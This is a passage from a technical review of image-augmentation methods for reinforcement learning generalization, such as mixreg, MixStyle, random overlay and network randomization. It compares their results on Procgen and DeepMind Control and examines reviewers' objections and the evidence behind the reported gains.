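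Smoothness also doesn't stop a network from using a simple, misleading cue. In another of their tests, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either part was enough to identify the class. Classifiers trained with and without the penalty both relied on the digit, and when the researchers randomized it, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 48%, about the level of guessing. A background colour that identifies a level is also a simple cue. The averaged targets in mixreg still contain each level's own value, so they don't remove the incentive Raileanu and Fergus described for networks to recognize levels.

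### Results on six games

Wang and colleagues tested mixreg on six Procgen games: CaveFlyer, Climber, Dodgeball, FruitBot, Jumper and StarPilot. They drew these at random from the 11 games left after excluding Chaser, Leaper and BossFight, where the generalization gap is small, and Maze and Heist, where plain PPO plays about as badly as a random policy. They trained on 500 levels for 200 million steps, with three runs for each setting.

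On unseen levels, mixreg beat plain PPO by a wide margin on average. It also gave more consistent gains than two general methods for reducing overfitting, L2 regularization (a penalty on large network weights) and batch normalization. Random cropping, random coloured boxes and random convolution did worse than mixreg, and in some games worse than plain PPO. Mixreg also improved Rainbow's scores and helped networks with two and four times as many channels, although in FruitBot the gain was mainly in learning speed.

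The average gain is probably larger than it would be across the whole suite, because the researchers chose games with room for improvement. They also ran mixreg and plain PPO on the other ten games, and noted that mixreg struggles in maze-like games and in Plunder.

Mixreg beat one of the weakest forms of random convolution, so the result may not hold for stronger ones. Wang and colleagues used RAD's version, which on average did much worse than DrAC's in Ko and Ok's tests. Wang and colleagues did make the comparison with random cropping fairer. RAD's published code cropped a 64 by 64 pixel window from a 64 by 64 pixel frame, which changes nothing, so they wrote their own version that first enlarges the frame to 75 by 75 pixels.

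The scores are running averages from training. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* found that mixreg's code runs the agent on unseen levels alongside the training levels and averages the returns of recent episodes, so each score covers several successive versions of the policy. The training scores come from the same procedure, so the two are comparable, but neither measures the finished agent.

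### Taking the method apart

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed the frames but kept the training targets of the frame with the larger weight. In some games, this version was no better than plain PPO, so mixing the targets matters. Similarly, mixing only the images helped image classifiers very little.

One reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues objected that a mixed frame's value usually differs from that of either source, so mixing frames while keeping one source's target adds variety and wrong targets at the same time. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of variety. It does compare two ways of assigning targets to mixed frames, which have no true targets. If the agent keeps the heavier frame's target, the value target in the worked example is 7 for every λ above 0.5 and 1 for every λ below it, so two nearly identical frames can have very different targets.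 With averaging, the target changes gradually from 7 to 1. Averaging works better, which is some evidence for using targets that change linearly with λ.

Stronger mixing doesn't help, and raising α from 0.2 to 1 lowered the scores in some games, including StarPilot, Climber and FruitBot. The reviewer thought the settings performed fairly similarly, and with three runs per setting, small differences are weak evidence. A drop would still make sense, because the heavier frame's average weight falls from 0.90 to 0.75 and the agent sees far fewer frames that resemble the real game.

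Mixreg combines well with some other methods. In StarPilot, L2 regularization, random cropping and coloured boxes each beat plain PPO, and adding mixreg to any of them further raised the score on unseen levels and reduced the generalization gap. The benefits of mixreg and L2 regularization didn't completely overlap in this game, even though both methods constrain the network.

### Measurements of smoothness

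To check whether mixreg makes the network smoother, Wang and colleagues sampled a million pairs of frames and computed the ratio

‖f(s_i) − f(s_j)‖ / ‖s_i − s_j‖,

where f(s) is the network's internal representation of frame s. The largest of these ratios is an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the representation can change as the frame changes. If two frames are 10 units apart and their representations are 30 units apart, the ratio is 3. The estimate was smaller with mixreg than with plain PPO, in line with the mathematics of mixup.

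This is weaker evidence for a smooth policy than it seems, because the measurement covers only the internal representation. Halving every number in that representation and doubling the weights of the next layer would halve the ratio but leave the action probabilities unchanged. Measuring the action probabilities directly would avoid this problem.

Wang and colleagues also blended three random frames from test levels in all proportions and plotted the value the network predicted for each blend. In six games, the values changed more smoothly after training with full mixreg than after training that mixed only the frames. Full mixreg therefore had its intended effect on blends of unfamiliar frames. But an agent never sees such blends when it plays, so smooth values there don't guarantee good predictions on real frames.

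### Fine-tuning on the test levels

Wang and colleagues also tested whether mixreg teaches the network more useful features. They froze the image-processing layers of trained agents and trained only the last layers, which produce the policy and the value, on the test levels for another 60 million steps. All agents used plain PPO at this stage, and those originally trained with mixreg scored much higher.

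In this experiment, both kinds of agent could learn the right responses to the test levels, and they differed only in their features. The higher scores therefore suggest that mixreg's features contain more of the information needed to play new levels. In a second experiment, the researchers let the whole network continue to learn. An agent pretrained with mixreg learned the test levels faster than one starting from scratch, but almost any pretraining on the same game would help somewhat.

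### Static backgrounds

The reviewer also proposed a less flattering explanation for the results. Averaging two frames blurs whatever moves between them and leaves the rest sharp, so mixing could help the network identify the background. By the reviewer's count, 8 of the 16 Procgen games have a fixed camera, and 7 of those have a static background, so mixreg might do better on Procgen than elsewhere.

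Wang and colleagues replied that, in their results for all 16 games, mixreg seemed to work better in games with moving backgrounds. The reviewer's explanation would lead us to expect the opposite, although the games differ in many other ways and Wang and colleagues left the pattern for future work. The explanation also fits poorly with how mixreg pairs frames. A background stays sharp only if both frames show the same one, and about 99% of pairs come from different levels, which usually have different backgrounds. Only features that all levels share, such as a fixed border, would stand out in most mixed frames.

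The reviewer's broader concern was that results from Procgen might not carry over to other tasks. The summary of the paper's reviews repeats the concern that testing only on image-based environments could be misleading. Wang and colleagues report no results from outside Procgen and acknowledge that they don't know how mixreg would perform on other kinds of data.

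## Mixing image styles and unrelated photographs

Mixreg averages the training targets because each frame shows a situation with its own best action and value. The first frame's target can stay unchanged if the second image adds nothing that affects the task. MixStyle takes only the second frame's style, roughly its colours and textures. Random overlay replaces the second frame with a photograph from outside the game.

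### How MixStyle works

*Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) mixes frames inside the network. Each channel in a convolutional layer is a grid of numbers that measure how strongly some pattern appears at each position. Earlier work on repainting photographs in the style of other pictures had shown that the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the early layers carry much of an image's style. MixStyle averages these two numbers between frames but keeps the arrangement of values on the grid.

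For the channels f and f′ of two frames, it computes

γ = λσ(f) + (1 − λ)σ(f′),

β = λμ(f) + (1 − λ)μ(f′),

MixStyle(f, f′) = γ · (f − μ(f)) / σ(f) + β.

Here μ and σ are a channel's mean and standard deviation over all positions, and λ is the mixing coefficient. The example below has two channels with four positions each and uses λ = 0.25.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values in frame f | 2, 6, 2, 6 | 1, 1, 3, 3 |
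| Mean and standard deviation of f | 4 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| Mean and standard deviation of f′ | 10 and 4 | 6 and 3 |
| Mixed mean and standard deviation | 8.5 and 3.5 | 5 and 2.5 |
| New values | 5, 12, 5, 12 | 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 7.5 |

In channel 1, the low values are one standard deviation below the mean, so they become 8.5 − 3.5 = 5. The high values become 12 and stay at the second and fourth positions. If they mark coins, the coins are still there, so the action, advantage and value target of frame f still apply.

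MixStyle draws λ from Beta(0.1, 0.1), which puts 81% of draws within 0.1 of 0 or 1. In mixreg, such draws would barely change the picture. In MixStyle, a λ near 1 keeps the frame's own style, but a λ near 0 replaces it almost entirely, so about two draws in five produce a large change. The layer is active in half of the training passes and never at test time. In a longer paper, *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) add that the layer blocks gradients through the means and standard deviations so that training can't erase the augmentation's effect.

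MixStyle is more limited than random convolution. It never turns a channel's high values into low ones, whereas a random convolution often swaps bright and dark. It also sets each channel's mean between the means of two training frames, so it recombines styles the agent has already seen. It should therefore help little when the agent trains on a single background.

### Where the layer goes

The position of the layer determines whether the target can stay the same. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18, which has four blocks of layers, on three of the four PACS picture domains and evaluating it on the fourth.

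| MixStyle after | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No block | 79.5 |
| Block 1 | 80.1 |
| Blocks 1 and 2 | 81.6 |
| Blocks 1, 2 and 3 | 82.8 |
| All four blocks | 75.6 |

After the last block, the network averages each channel and passes these means to the classifier. The means identify the object, so mixing them changes the content but not the label. A similar problem could arise in a game if a late channel detects enemies, because its mean depends on the number of enemies on screen.

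Both methods that mixed pixels scored lower on PACS than the network with no mixing. Ordinary mixup scored 78.5%, and a version that mixed the images but not the labels scored 77.3%. The PACS domains differ mainly in style, which favours MixStyle.

### Results on CoinRun

For CoinRun, Zhou and colleagues placed MixStyle after the first and second of the network's three convolutional stages. They trained PPO agents on 500 levels and tested them on new levels of the highest difficulty. Their baseline already included data augmentation and a penalty on large weights. They also added MixStyle to IBAC-SNI, a stronger method that limits the information the network retains about each frame. IBAC-SNI keeps training stable by combining noisy and noise-free versions of the network.

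MixStyle clearly improved the baseline's test performance and reduced the variation between runs. The baseline with MixStyle came close to IBAC-SNI, and IBAC-SNI with MixStyle outperformed both. The generalization gap also shrank in both cases. The papers show these results only as learning curves, so the gains are hard to quantify. The experiment also did not test plain PPO with only MixStyle added.

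### Blending a frame with a photograph

Hansen and Wang introduced random overlay as part of SODA (soft data augmentation). For a frame o and a photograph ε, the blended frame is

o′ = (1 − α)o + αε,

with α = 0.5. The photographs come from Places, a dataset of 1.8 million scenes.

Suppose a walker's leg has a brightness of 0.8 and the floor behind it 0.3. If the photograph has a brightness of 0.1 where the leg is and 0.9 where the floor is, averaging the two images gives 0.45 for the leg and 0.60 for the floor, so the leg is now darker than the floor. Another photograph would change the contrast differently, but the original frame always makes up half of the blend.

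The photograph has no action, reward or value, and it doesn't change the walker's situation, so the correct target is the original frame's. If the second image were another game frame mixed in at equal weight, nothing in the result would indicate which of the two situations the network should respond to.

Later work varies the weight. *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026) trains robot policies on blends that keep 60% of the original image. A guided version uses a mask that estimates which regions matter for the task, and keeps between 30% and 80% of the original at each pixel. It uses these limits because the mask is coarse, and completely hiding or preserving a region can hurt performance.

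### What SODA adds to overlay

SODA builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns Q values and a policy for continuous movements. The reinforcement learning loss uses only ordinary frames, with a random crop, and the photographs enter through a separate consistency loss:

L = ‖ ẑ/‖ẑ‖ − z\*/‖z\*‖ ‖².

The target z\* is a vector of 100 numbers that a slowly changing copy of the network computes from the ordinary frame. The network being trained predicts z\* from the blended frame, and its prediction is ẑ. Each vector is divided by its length, so the loss depends only on their directions. It is 0 if they point the same way and 4 if they point in opposite directions.

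Hansen and Wang also tested each augmentation without SODA, by feeding the altered frames directly to SAC. The table gives the average return over five DeepMind Control tasks with video in the sky.

| Altered frames enter | Random convolution | Random overlay |
|---|---|---|
| The reinforcement learning loss | 277 | 743 |
| Only the consistency loss | 583 | 810 |

Random crops alone averaged 521. Overlay therefore helps a great deal even without SODA, while random convolution helps only when combined with the consistency loss. Hansen and Wang suspect that random convolution covers fewer kinds of change, such as local changes in colour and texture.

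On the robot task, where the arm pushes a yellow cube to a red disc, SODA with overlay scored 18.0 under random colours, compared with 7.2 for plain SAC. SODA with random convolution scored 1.4.

### Overlay in a world model

Ha, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Dream to Generalize*, use overlay in Dr. G, an agent with a world model. The model it builds on, Dreamer, learns by reconstructing each frame, which forces it to represent the background too. Dr. G drops the reconstruction and uses three other losses:

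- The representation of a blended frame has to match that of a slightly shifted copy of the same frame more closely than those of other frames.
- The model's predicted state has to match the representation of the real blended frame.
- A further network has to work out which action the agent took from two successive predicted states.

Across six DeepMind Control tasks with video over the whole background, Dr. G averaged 509, SODA 244 and Dreamer 52, with three runs per task. With video only in the sky, SODA did better than Dr. G on two of the six tasks.

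These scores don't isolate the effect of overlay, because Dr. G also uses different losses from Dreamer. The main ablation removes losses but always keeps overlay. Performance collapses without the second loss, but Ha and colleagues point out that this loss is essential for training the world model without reconstruction. Dr. G's advantage may also depend on the version of Dreamer and the test. In the broader tests in *VIGOR*, Dr. G averaged 624 and the newer DreamerV3 averaged 635.

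### Alternating overlay and random convolution

T2RD, the method in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, chooses overlay or random convolution with equal probability for each batch. It splits the network's representation into a content half and a style half, and the policy receives only the content. One loss trains the network to produce the same content for a frame and its altered copy. A second trains it to reconstruct the original representation from the altered copy's content and the original's style, and a third trains it to predict the next frame's content.

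The table shows T2RD's average return on three DeepMind Control tasks with each choice of augmentation.

| Augmentation | Strong colour changes | Video in the sky | Video over the whole background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | 925 | 634 | 284 |
| Random overlay | 845 | 860 | 609 |
| Either, with equal probability | 935 | 928 | 818 |

Even a small share of the other augmentation helps. On the finger-spinning task with video over the whole background, overlay alone scored 464. Using random convolution for one batch in ten raised the score to 703, and an equal split raised it to 833.

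The ablation of the three losses keeps both augmentations throughout, so it can't measure their contribution. A separate experiment comes closer to measuring it by adding the same two augmentations to other methods. The next table shows results averaged over the finger and cart-pole tasks, with video covering the whole background.

| Method | Overlay only | Overlay or random convolution |
|---|---|---|
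| SODA | 366 | 502 |
| T2RD | 492 | 779 |

Adding random convolution to SODA with overlay gains 136 points, and switching from SODA to T2RD gains 126. Doing both gains 413, more than the sum of the two. Much of T2RD's lead over earlier methods therefore depends on its augmentation, but SODA still scores lower with the same augmentation.

### Overlay for the critic only

Overlay can also ruin training. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, used it in PPO training of large pretrained models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The models acted on clean images, and the blended images appeared only in the updates. The table shows the success rate of one model, π0.5, on 1,662 visually altered tasks.

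| Blended images go to | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 73.9 |
| The policy and the value network | 0.1 |
| The policy only | 4.3 |
| The value network only | 81.7 |

Grooten and Vanschoren think the policy fails because PPO clips too many of its updates. This fits the objection to RAD's mismatched probability ratio, since the mismatch doesn't affect the value network. The image-processing layers were frozen, so better value predictions could help the policy only by making the advantages more accurate.

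Giving the photograph a weight of 0.5 worked best, but every weight from 0.1 to 0.9 beat no augmentation, with success rates between 76.6% and 81.7%. Each setting had only one training run, so the ranking of the weights is uncertain. On a second model, GR00T N1.5, overlay left the average at 66.0%, while small random shifts of the image raised it to 76.0%.

### Comparing the three kinds of mixing

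| Method | What it mixes | Training target | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixreg | Pixels of two frames | Average of both | None |
| MixStyle | Channel means and standard deviations of two frames | Unchanged | None |
| Random overlay | Pixels of a frame and a photograph | Unchanged | A large photo collection |

Mixreg and MixStyle depend on differences between training levels, whereas overlay can add variety even when every training frame has the same background.

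Direct comparisons with mixreg are rare. The experiments with MixStyle, SODA, Dr. G and T2RD don't include it and use different tasks from Wang and colleagues, so the methods can't be ranked by comparing their scores.

One direct comparison comes from *Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Policy-Aware Adversarial Data Augmentation*, whose method, PAADA, alters frames to make them hard for the current policy. Starting from a recorded frame s_t with action *a* and advantage A, it adjusts the pixels to minimize

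log π(a | s) · A + 0.01 · ‖s − s_t‖².

When the agent took a good action on a recorded frame, PAADA finds a similar image on which the agent is less likely to repeat that action. It replaces half of the recorded frames with such images and keeps the original actions and rewards. An optional last step blends pairs of frames and averages their rewards and advantages, much as mixreg does. The table gives the average score on four Procgen games, after rescaling each game's scores to a common range.

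| Training levels | PPO | Mixreg | PAADA | PAADA with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 250 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 125 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Mixreg alone does better than PAADA alone with 500 and 250 levels, and combining them does slightly better than either. The published spreads measure variation across the last 100 evaluations, not across separate training runs, so the combination's small lead over mixreg is weak evidence that combining them helps.

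PAADA blends frames from the same 256-step recording of one level, while mixreg usually pairs frames from different levels. Mixing still raised PAADA's score from 0.28 to 0.37 with 500 levels, which suggests that blending frames can help even when both come from the same level.

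## How much training diversity the perturbations add

Perturbed images are an easily produced substitute for new levels, so their value can be measured in levels. The effective diversity of a perturbation is the number of real levels plain PPO would need to match the score on unseen levels of an agent trained with the perturbation. When Wang and colleagues submitted their mixreg paper to NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published it, a reviewer suggested a measure of this kind, and they replied that they would leave it for future work. Several published experiments still allow a rough estimate.

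### Reading the number off a curve

Let S(n) be plain PPO's average score on unseen levels after training on n levels. If a perturbed agent scores s, its effective diversity is the number of training levels m at which plain PPO gets the same score, so S(m) = s.

The CoinRun results of Cobbe and colleagues provide such a curve. Plain PPO scored 80.3 with 500 training levels and 90.9 with 2,000. Suppose a perturbed agent trained on 500 levels scores 85, which is 44% of the way from one score to the other. If the score rises evenly with each doubling of the levels, then

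m = 500 × 4^0.44 ≈ 920,

so the perturbation is worth about 420 extra levels.

The estimate of m becomes unreliable where the curve flattens. A one-point gain corresponds to about 70 extra levels for an agent trained on 500, but more than 4,000 for an agent trained on 4,000, so a little noise in the score can change m greatly. The estimate also depends on the network, the length of training and the kind of test.

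Changes unrelated to images can also raise m. The older, smaller network in the CoinRun study scored 70.5 with 500 levels, and the newer one would reach that score with about 160. By this measure, switching to the newer network is equivalent to a threefold increase in levels, although it adds no variety to the data. Effective diversity therefore measures the size of an improvement without identifying its cause.

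### Mixreg with fewer levels

Wang and colleagues trained agents with plain PPO and with mixreg on training sets of different sizes. Mixreg did better on unseen levels across these sizes and needed fewer training levels to match plain PPO. The paper shows this only in plots, so it is hard to say how many fewer.

In the four-game comparison in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Policy-Aware Adversarial Data Augmentation*, mixreg with 125 and 250 levels scored just above plain PPO with twice as many, so it helped slightly more than doubling the training set. With 500 levels, mixreg scored higher than PPO did with the most levels tested, so the same estimate can't be made. The margins of 0.01 and 0.02 are too small to give a precise factor, and the four games may not represent the other twelve.

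Both comparisons hold the training time fixed. A method that simply learns faster could therefore also appear to need fewer levels.

### RAD with half the levels

Laskin and colleagues compared plain PPO with RAD on three Procgen games, training each method on 100 and on 200 levels. They reported that RAD trained on 100 levels beat plain PPO trained on 200 in BigFish and StarPilot. The table shows scores on unseen levels after 20 million steps, averaged over three runs.

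| Game | PPO, 100 levels | PPO, 200 levels | RAD with its best alteration, 100 levels | RAD with random convolution, 200 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 (random crop) | 1.2 |
| StarPilot | 18.0 | 20.3 | 22.4 (coloured boxes) | 11.0 |
| Jumper | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 (colour jitter) | 5.2 |

On BigFish and StarPilot, the right alteration thus helped at least as much as 100 extra training levels. On Jumper, the difference is within the noise. Laskin and colleagues attribute this weaker result to the game's changing map layouts.

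This result doesn't extend to random convolution. With 200 levels, it did no better than plain PPO with 100 on any of the three games, and it did worse on BigFish and StarPilot. Its effective diversity was therefore at most half the number of levels the agent trained on. This may be partly due to RAD, which has no consistency loss and is therefore poorly suited to such a strong alteration.

The comparison also favoured the winning alterations because each was the best of eight by its score on unseen levels. Selecting the highest score favours lucky results, especially with only three runs. The meta-review of the paper by Laskin and colleagues asked for ten or more runs in some experiments that had only three or four.

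### One randomized environment against 16 or 25

Lee and colleagues compared network randomization with domain randomization, which varies the scenery in the simulator. They trained their agent in a single environment and plain PPO in either one or many. The table shows rewards in unseen environments, with standard deviations.

| Task | PPO, one environment | PPO, many environments | Network randomization, one environment |
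|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab maze | 55.4 ± 33.2 | 218.3 ± 99.2 (16) | 358.2 ± 81.5 |
| Robot lifting a block | 59.2 ± 31.9 | 168.8 ± 155.8 (25) | 356.8 ± 15.4 |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that the random layer helped more than training on 16 environments did in the maze, and more than training on 25 did on the robot task. These environments differ only in appearance, so the results don't measure generalization to new layouts.

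The 16 maze environments combined only four floor styles with four wall styles, and the tests used the other six floors and six walls. PPO trained on just eight textures, whereas the random layer supplied a new colour scheme at every iteration. Domain randomization with thousands of random textures would have been a stronger baseline.

In the robot comparison, the 25 training environments combined five table colours with five block colours, but the test environments also had new floors. A random layer recolours everything, including the floor, so it covered a change that the training environments left out.

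If the standard deviation of 155.8 measures the spread between the three runs, at least one run scored below 80 and another above 250. Some agents may have learned the task well from 25 environments while others barely learned it. The published comparison gives only test scores, so it doesn't show whether low-scoring agents failed to learn the task or failed to generalize. With so few runs, a gap as large as the one between 168.8 and 356.8 would arise by chance about one time in six.

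### The wider comparison on Procgen

Raileanu and colleagues tested the methods on all 16 Procgen games with 200 training levels, 25 million steps and ten runs per game. They report PPO-normalized return, which is a method's score on each game as a percentage of plain PPO's. The table gives averages over the games, with the median in the last column.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels | Unseen levels, median game |
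|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Rand-FM (network randomization) | 87.6 | 78.0 | 91.6 |
| Mixreg | 104.2 | 114.6 | 105.9 |
| Prioritized level replay | 106.7 | 128.3 | 107.1 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 | 118.5 |

Network randomization comes out below plain PPO, and mixreg's gain is modest.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) changes how often the agent plays each training level and leaves the images unchanged. After an episode, the method scores the level by the average size of the advantage estimates, which are large when the returns differ from what the agent predicted. The agent then mostly replays levels with high scores, and sometimes levels it hasn't played for a long time. Levels that are still far too hard for the agent tend to score low, because it correctly predicts that it will fail.

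This method uses the same 200 levels and frames as plain PPO, so its 28% gain can't come from added variety, yet it still beats mixreg. A high score on unseen levels is therefore weak evidence that a perturbation works by making the data more diverse.

UCB-DrAC picks one of eight alterations before each update and applies it through DrAC's consistency loss. It favours alterations that recently led to high returns and those it has rarely tried. Most of its gain seems to come from random cropping, since using crops on every game scored 132.7, compared with 103.4 for choosing an alteration at random. Random convolution was the best of the eight only on CoinRun and Jumper.

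Another version, Meta-DrAC, learned the weights of a 3 by 3 convolution instead of drawing them at random. It averaged 101.2 on unseen levels. So even with a consistency loss, altering frames with a convolution gained almost nothing on average across the suite.

### Why network randomization did so badly

Rand-FM's average of 78.0 hides a sharp split between games. On BigFish, BossFight, Chaser, Dodgeball and StarPilot, it scored between 15% and 36% of plain PPO's result. On the other 11 games, it averaged about 101%. (This uses a PPO score of 1.7 on Dodgeball. The printed 11.7 must be a misprint, because it doesn't reproduce the published averages.)

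Some individual scores are strange. The next table compares Rand-FM with IBAC-SNI, which limits the information the network retains. Each cell gives the training score, then the score on unseen levels.

| Game | PPO | Rand-FM | IBAC-SNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 29.8 / 24.7 | 26.3 / 8.8 | 26.7 / 4.9 |
| BossFight | 8.5 / 7.7 | 5.6 / 1.7 | 7.9 / 1.0 |
| CoinRun | 9.3 / 8.5 | 9.6 / 9.3 | 9.6 / 8.7 |
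| Leaper | 5.5 / 4.9 | 3.2 / 6.2 | 2.7 / 6.8 |
| Maze | 9.1 / 5.7 | 8.9 / 8.0 | 8.2 / 10.0 |

On StarPilot, both methods learned the training levels almost as well as plain PPO, but their scores fell sharply on unseen levels. On Leaper, both scored about twice as high on unseen levels as in training, which is hard to explain as generalization. On 11 of the 16 games, the two methods' scores on unseen levels are either both higher or both lower than those of all six other methods in the per-game table.

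The two methods work differently, so it is odd that they succeed and fail together. Raileanu and colleagues used the original code for both, but built their own methods on a different PPO implementation. A difference in how the original code ran or tested the agents might explain part of the pattern. This is only a suspicion, because they say they used the same set-up for training and testing throughout.

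However, the bad results on StarPilot and BigFish are probably real. Laskin and colleagues used a different training method and also found very low scores for random convolution on both games. It seems safe to conclude that network randomization doesn't help on average in Procgen, but the 78.0 figure may exaggerate the harm.

### Why the original results looked so much better

The choice of test levels probably matters most. Lee and colleagues withheld half of CoinRun's themes from training, so every test level looked unfamiliar. In ordinary Procgen tests, the training and test levels use the same pool of backgrounds and objects. An agent trained on 200 levels has already seen much of that variety, so recolouring the frames adds less.

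Laskin and colleagues provide good evidence for this explanation because they ran both kinds of test. Random convolution did worse than random cropping on BigFish and StarPilot, but when they withheld half of the themes in a modified CoinRun, random convolution, colour jitter and coloured boxes all did better than cropping.

The choice of game also matters. Lee and colleagues developed their method, Rand-FM, on the platform game CoinRun, and Raileanu and colleagues used settings tuned for that game. CoinRun was one of the method's better games in their comparison, where Rand-FM scored 9.3 on unseen levels and both plain PPO and UCB-DrAC scored 8.5. Rand-FM may need other settings for a game with many small, fast projectiles.

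Training length is a less certain explanation. If Raileanu and colleagues' version of the method used 64 copies of the game, it made only about 1,500 draws of the random layer, as in Ko and Ok's tests, compared with 12,200 in Lee and colleagues' CoinRun experiments. Wang and colleagues trained for 200 million steps, but they ran 256 copies at once, so each iteration used more steps and the run had only about 3,050 iterations. None of these experiments varied only the number of draws.

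Averaging over ten random layers at test time probably matters less. Wang and colleagues left it out, and Raileanu and colleagues don't say whether they used it, but omitting it is unlikely to explain a StarPilot score only a third of plain PPO's.

### How independent the mixreg results are

The results for mixreg are more consistent across studies. Jiang and colleagues also tested it on all 16 games with 200 levels, and found that it averaged 113.8% of plain PPO's score on unseen levels, close to the 114.6% in Raileanu and colleagues' table. It scored higher than plain PPO on 13 games, the same on CoinRun, and slightly lower on Heist and Maze.

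The two papers may not be fully independent. Both give prioritized level replay a mean of 128.3 and a standard deviation of 5.8, so one almost certainly copied the figures from the other. The mixreg figures differ slightly, but that could mean separate runs or the same runs divided by different PPO scores. Results in later papers also need to be checked for copied figures. For example, if a table lists Rand-FM's StarPilot score as 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.7, those numbers probably come from Raileanu and colleagues, not from a replication.

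The gain is smaller than Wang and colleagues' selection of six games suggested. The 16-game average is also affected in a big way by BigFish, where mixreg scored 6.9 and plain PPO 3.7. Without BigFish, mixreg's average falls from about 114% to 109%.

Jiang and colleagues had to change the method's main setting to get these results. The original α of 0.2 performed poorly, so they searched over a range of values and chose 0.01. This makes the mixing extremely weak:

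| | α = 0.2 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One frame has at least 99% of the weight | 42% of draws | 96% of draws |
| Both frames have at least 25% of the weight | 17% of draws | 1% of draws |

With α = 0.01, nearly every training frame looks like an ordinary frame, and only about one in a hundred is a clear blend. This fits poorly with the claim that mixreg works by filling the space between levels with varied new images. A small number of strong blends might be enough to make the network smoother, but the experiment doesn't test that.

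The low value of α may be partly due to other differences in training. On the hard protocol, Jiang and colleagues used batches half the size of those Wang and colleagues used, and α = 0.2 again did poorly while 0.01 worked best. Mixreg therefore seems to need retuning when the set-up changes.

### Is mixreg just a better way to learn?

The reviewer who raised the issue of static backgrounds in Wang and colleagues' work also noticed that mixreg learned faster than plain PPO on the training levels. The reviewer suggested that mixreg might improve only optimization, not generalization. An agent that plays better everywhere will also play better on new levels. Wang and colleagues' published reply doesn't address this point.

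The later training scores count against the strong form of the objection. In Raileanu and colleagues' comparison, mixreg raised the average score by 4.2% on training levels and by 14.6% on unseen ones. If it only helped agents learn the game, the two gains should be closer. The medians across games are stronger evidence, because mixreg scored slightly below plain PPO on training levels (95.8% of its score) and above it on unseen ones (105.9%).

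Better optimization could still explain part of the gain. Some games have a maximum score, so better learning may not show up in training scores. On CoinRun, for example, plain PPO already scores 9.3 out of 10 in training. Faster learning could also help an agent pick up general skills before it starts to memorize levels.

The objection applies more strongly to UCB-DrAC. Its score rose by 18.9% on the training levels and 39.7% on unseen levels, so nearly half of the gain on unseen levels is matched in training. Network randomization lowered both scores.

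Plotting performance against the number of training levels is a cleaner test of whether mixreg's advantage comes from diversity. With unlimited levels, the agent has no fixed set to memorize, so extra diversity should help very little. If diversity explains the advantage, mixreg's curve should meet plain PPO's as the number of levels grows. Any remaining difference would have to come from better learning. Both methods would need to train until they stop improving, or the one that learns faster would still look better.

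### Where the two methods stand

Other changes have brought larger gains on Procgen than either method. Raileanu and Fergus reached 162% of plain PPO's score on unseen levels by using a separate network to predict value. Jiang and colleagues reached 176.4% by combining prioritized level replay with UCB-DrAC, and the same combination reached 183% on the hard protocol.

The 176.4% average depends heavily on Dodgeball, where plain PPO scored 1.7 and the combination scored 10.3, about six times as much. Without Dodgeball, the average drops to roughly 147%, which is still far above mixreg.

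Larger networks help too, but mixreg still improved the larger networks that Wang and colleagues tested. It therefore seems more plausible as an addition to a stronger agent, since it takes little compute, than as an alternative to one. Jiang and colleagues didn't combine mixreg with prioritized level replay, so their results don't show how much of mixreg's 14% gain would remain.

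## Which test-time changes the perturbations cover

Comparing the images a perturbation can produce with the images the agent will see in the test is more informative than looking at average Procgen scores. The averages don't separate improvement on new backgrounds from improvement on new layouts.

### A test for coverage

A perturbation directly covers a test-time change if, for the same game state, some random draw of the perturbation turns the training frame into roughly the test frame.

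A random convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels in a small window around it, using the same weights at every position and adding no constant. It therefore covers the change from colour to grey. The usual conversion sets all three channels to 0.30 R + 0.59 G + 0.11 B, which is a one-pixel kernel with the same three weights for each output channel. It also covers swapping two channels, dimming the whole picture and blurring it slightly, since these are weighted sums too.

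A random convolution can't replace the background or change the layout. To turn a desert into a starry sky, the layer would have to treat the pixels behind the character differently from the character, and it has no source for the stars. It also can't imitate a lamp that brightens one corner, because it applies the same weights at every position. A 3 by 3 kernel with a single off-centre weight shifts the image, but only by one pixel, so the layer can't imitate larger camera movements.

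If pixel values run from 0 to 1, black is zero in every channel. A random convolution with no added constant outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, and any weighted sum of zeros is zero, so it can't recolour a black background except in a thin fringe around objects.

Mixreg covers even less by this test. Wang and colleagues describe a mixed frame as a point in the convex hull of two observations, the straight line between them. Each pixel's value therefore lies between the values of the two source pixels at the same position. Blending a red wall with a blue one can give a purple that neither frame contains, but blending can't produce values outside the range between the sources or add an object that neither has.

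| Change in the test | Random convolution | Mixreg |
|---|---|---|
| All colours turn grey | Covered | Not covered |
| All colours mix in a new way | Covered | Only between training colours |
| New picture in the background | Not covered | Not covered |
| Light on one part of the scene | Not covered | Not covered |
| Moved or turned camera | Not covered beyond one pixel | Not covered |
| New layout | Not covered | Not covered |

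Coverage means only that the test's colour scheme falls within the range of variation in training, and the agent may never have seen the test image itself. For a one-pixel kernel, the chance that all nine random weights fall within 0.1 of the weights that convert an image to greyscale is about one in 400 million, and Lee and colleagues' longer CoinRun runs used about 12,200 draws. The network still has to generalize from the colour schemes in training to the one in the test.

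### A new appearance acts like a new policy

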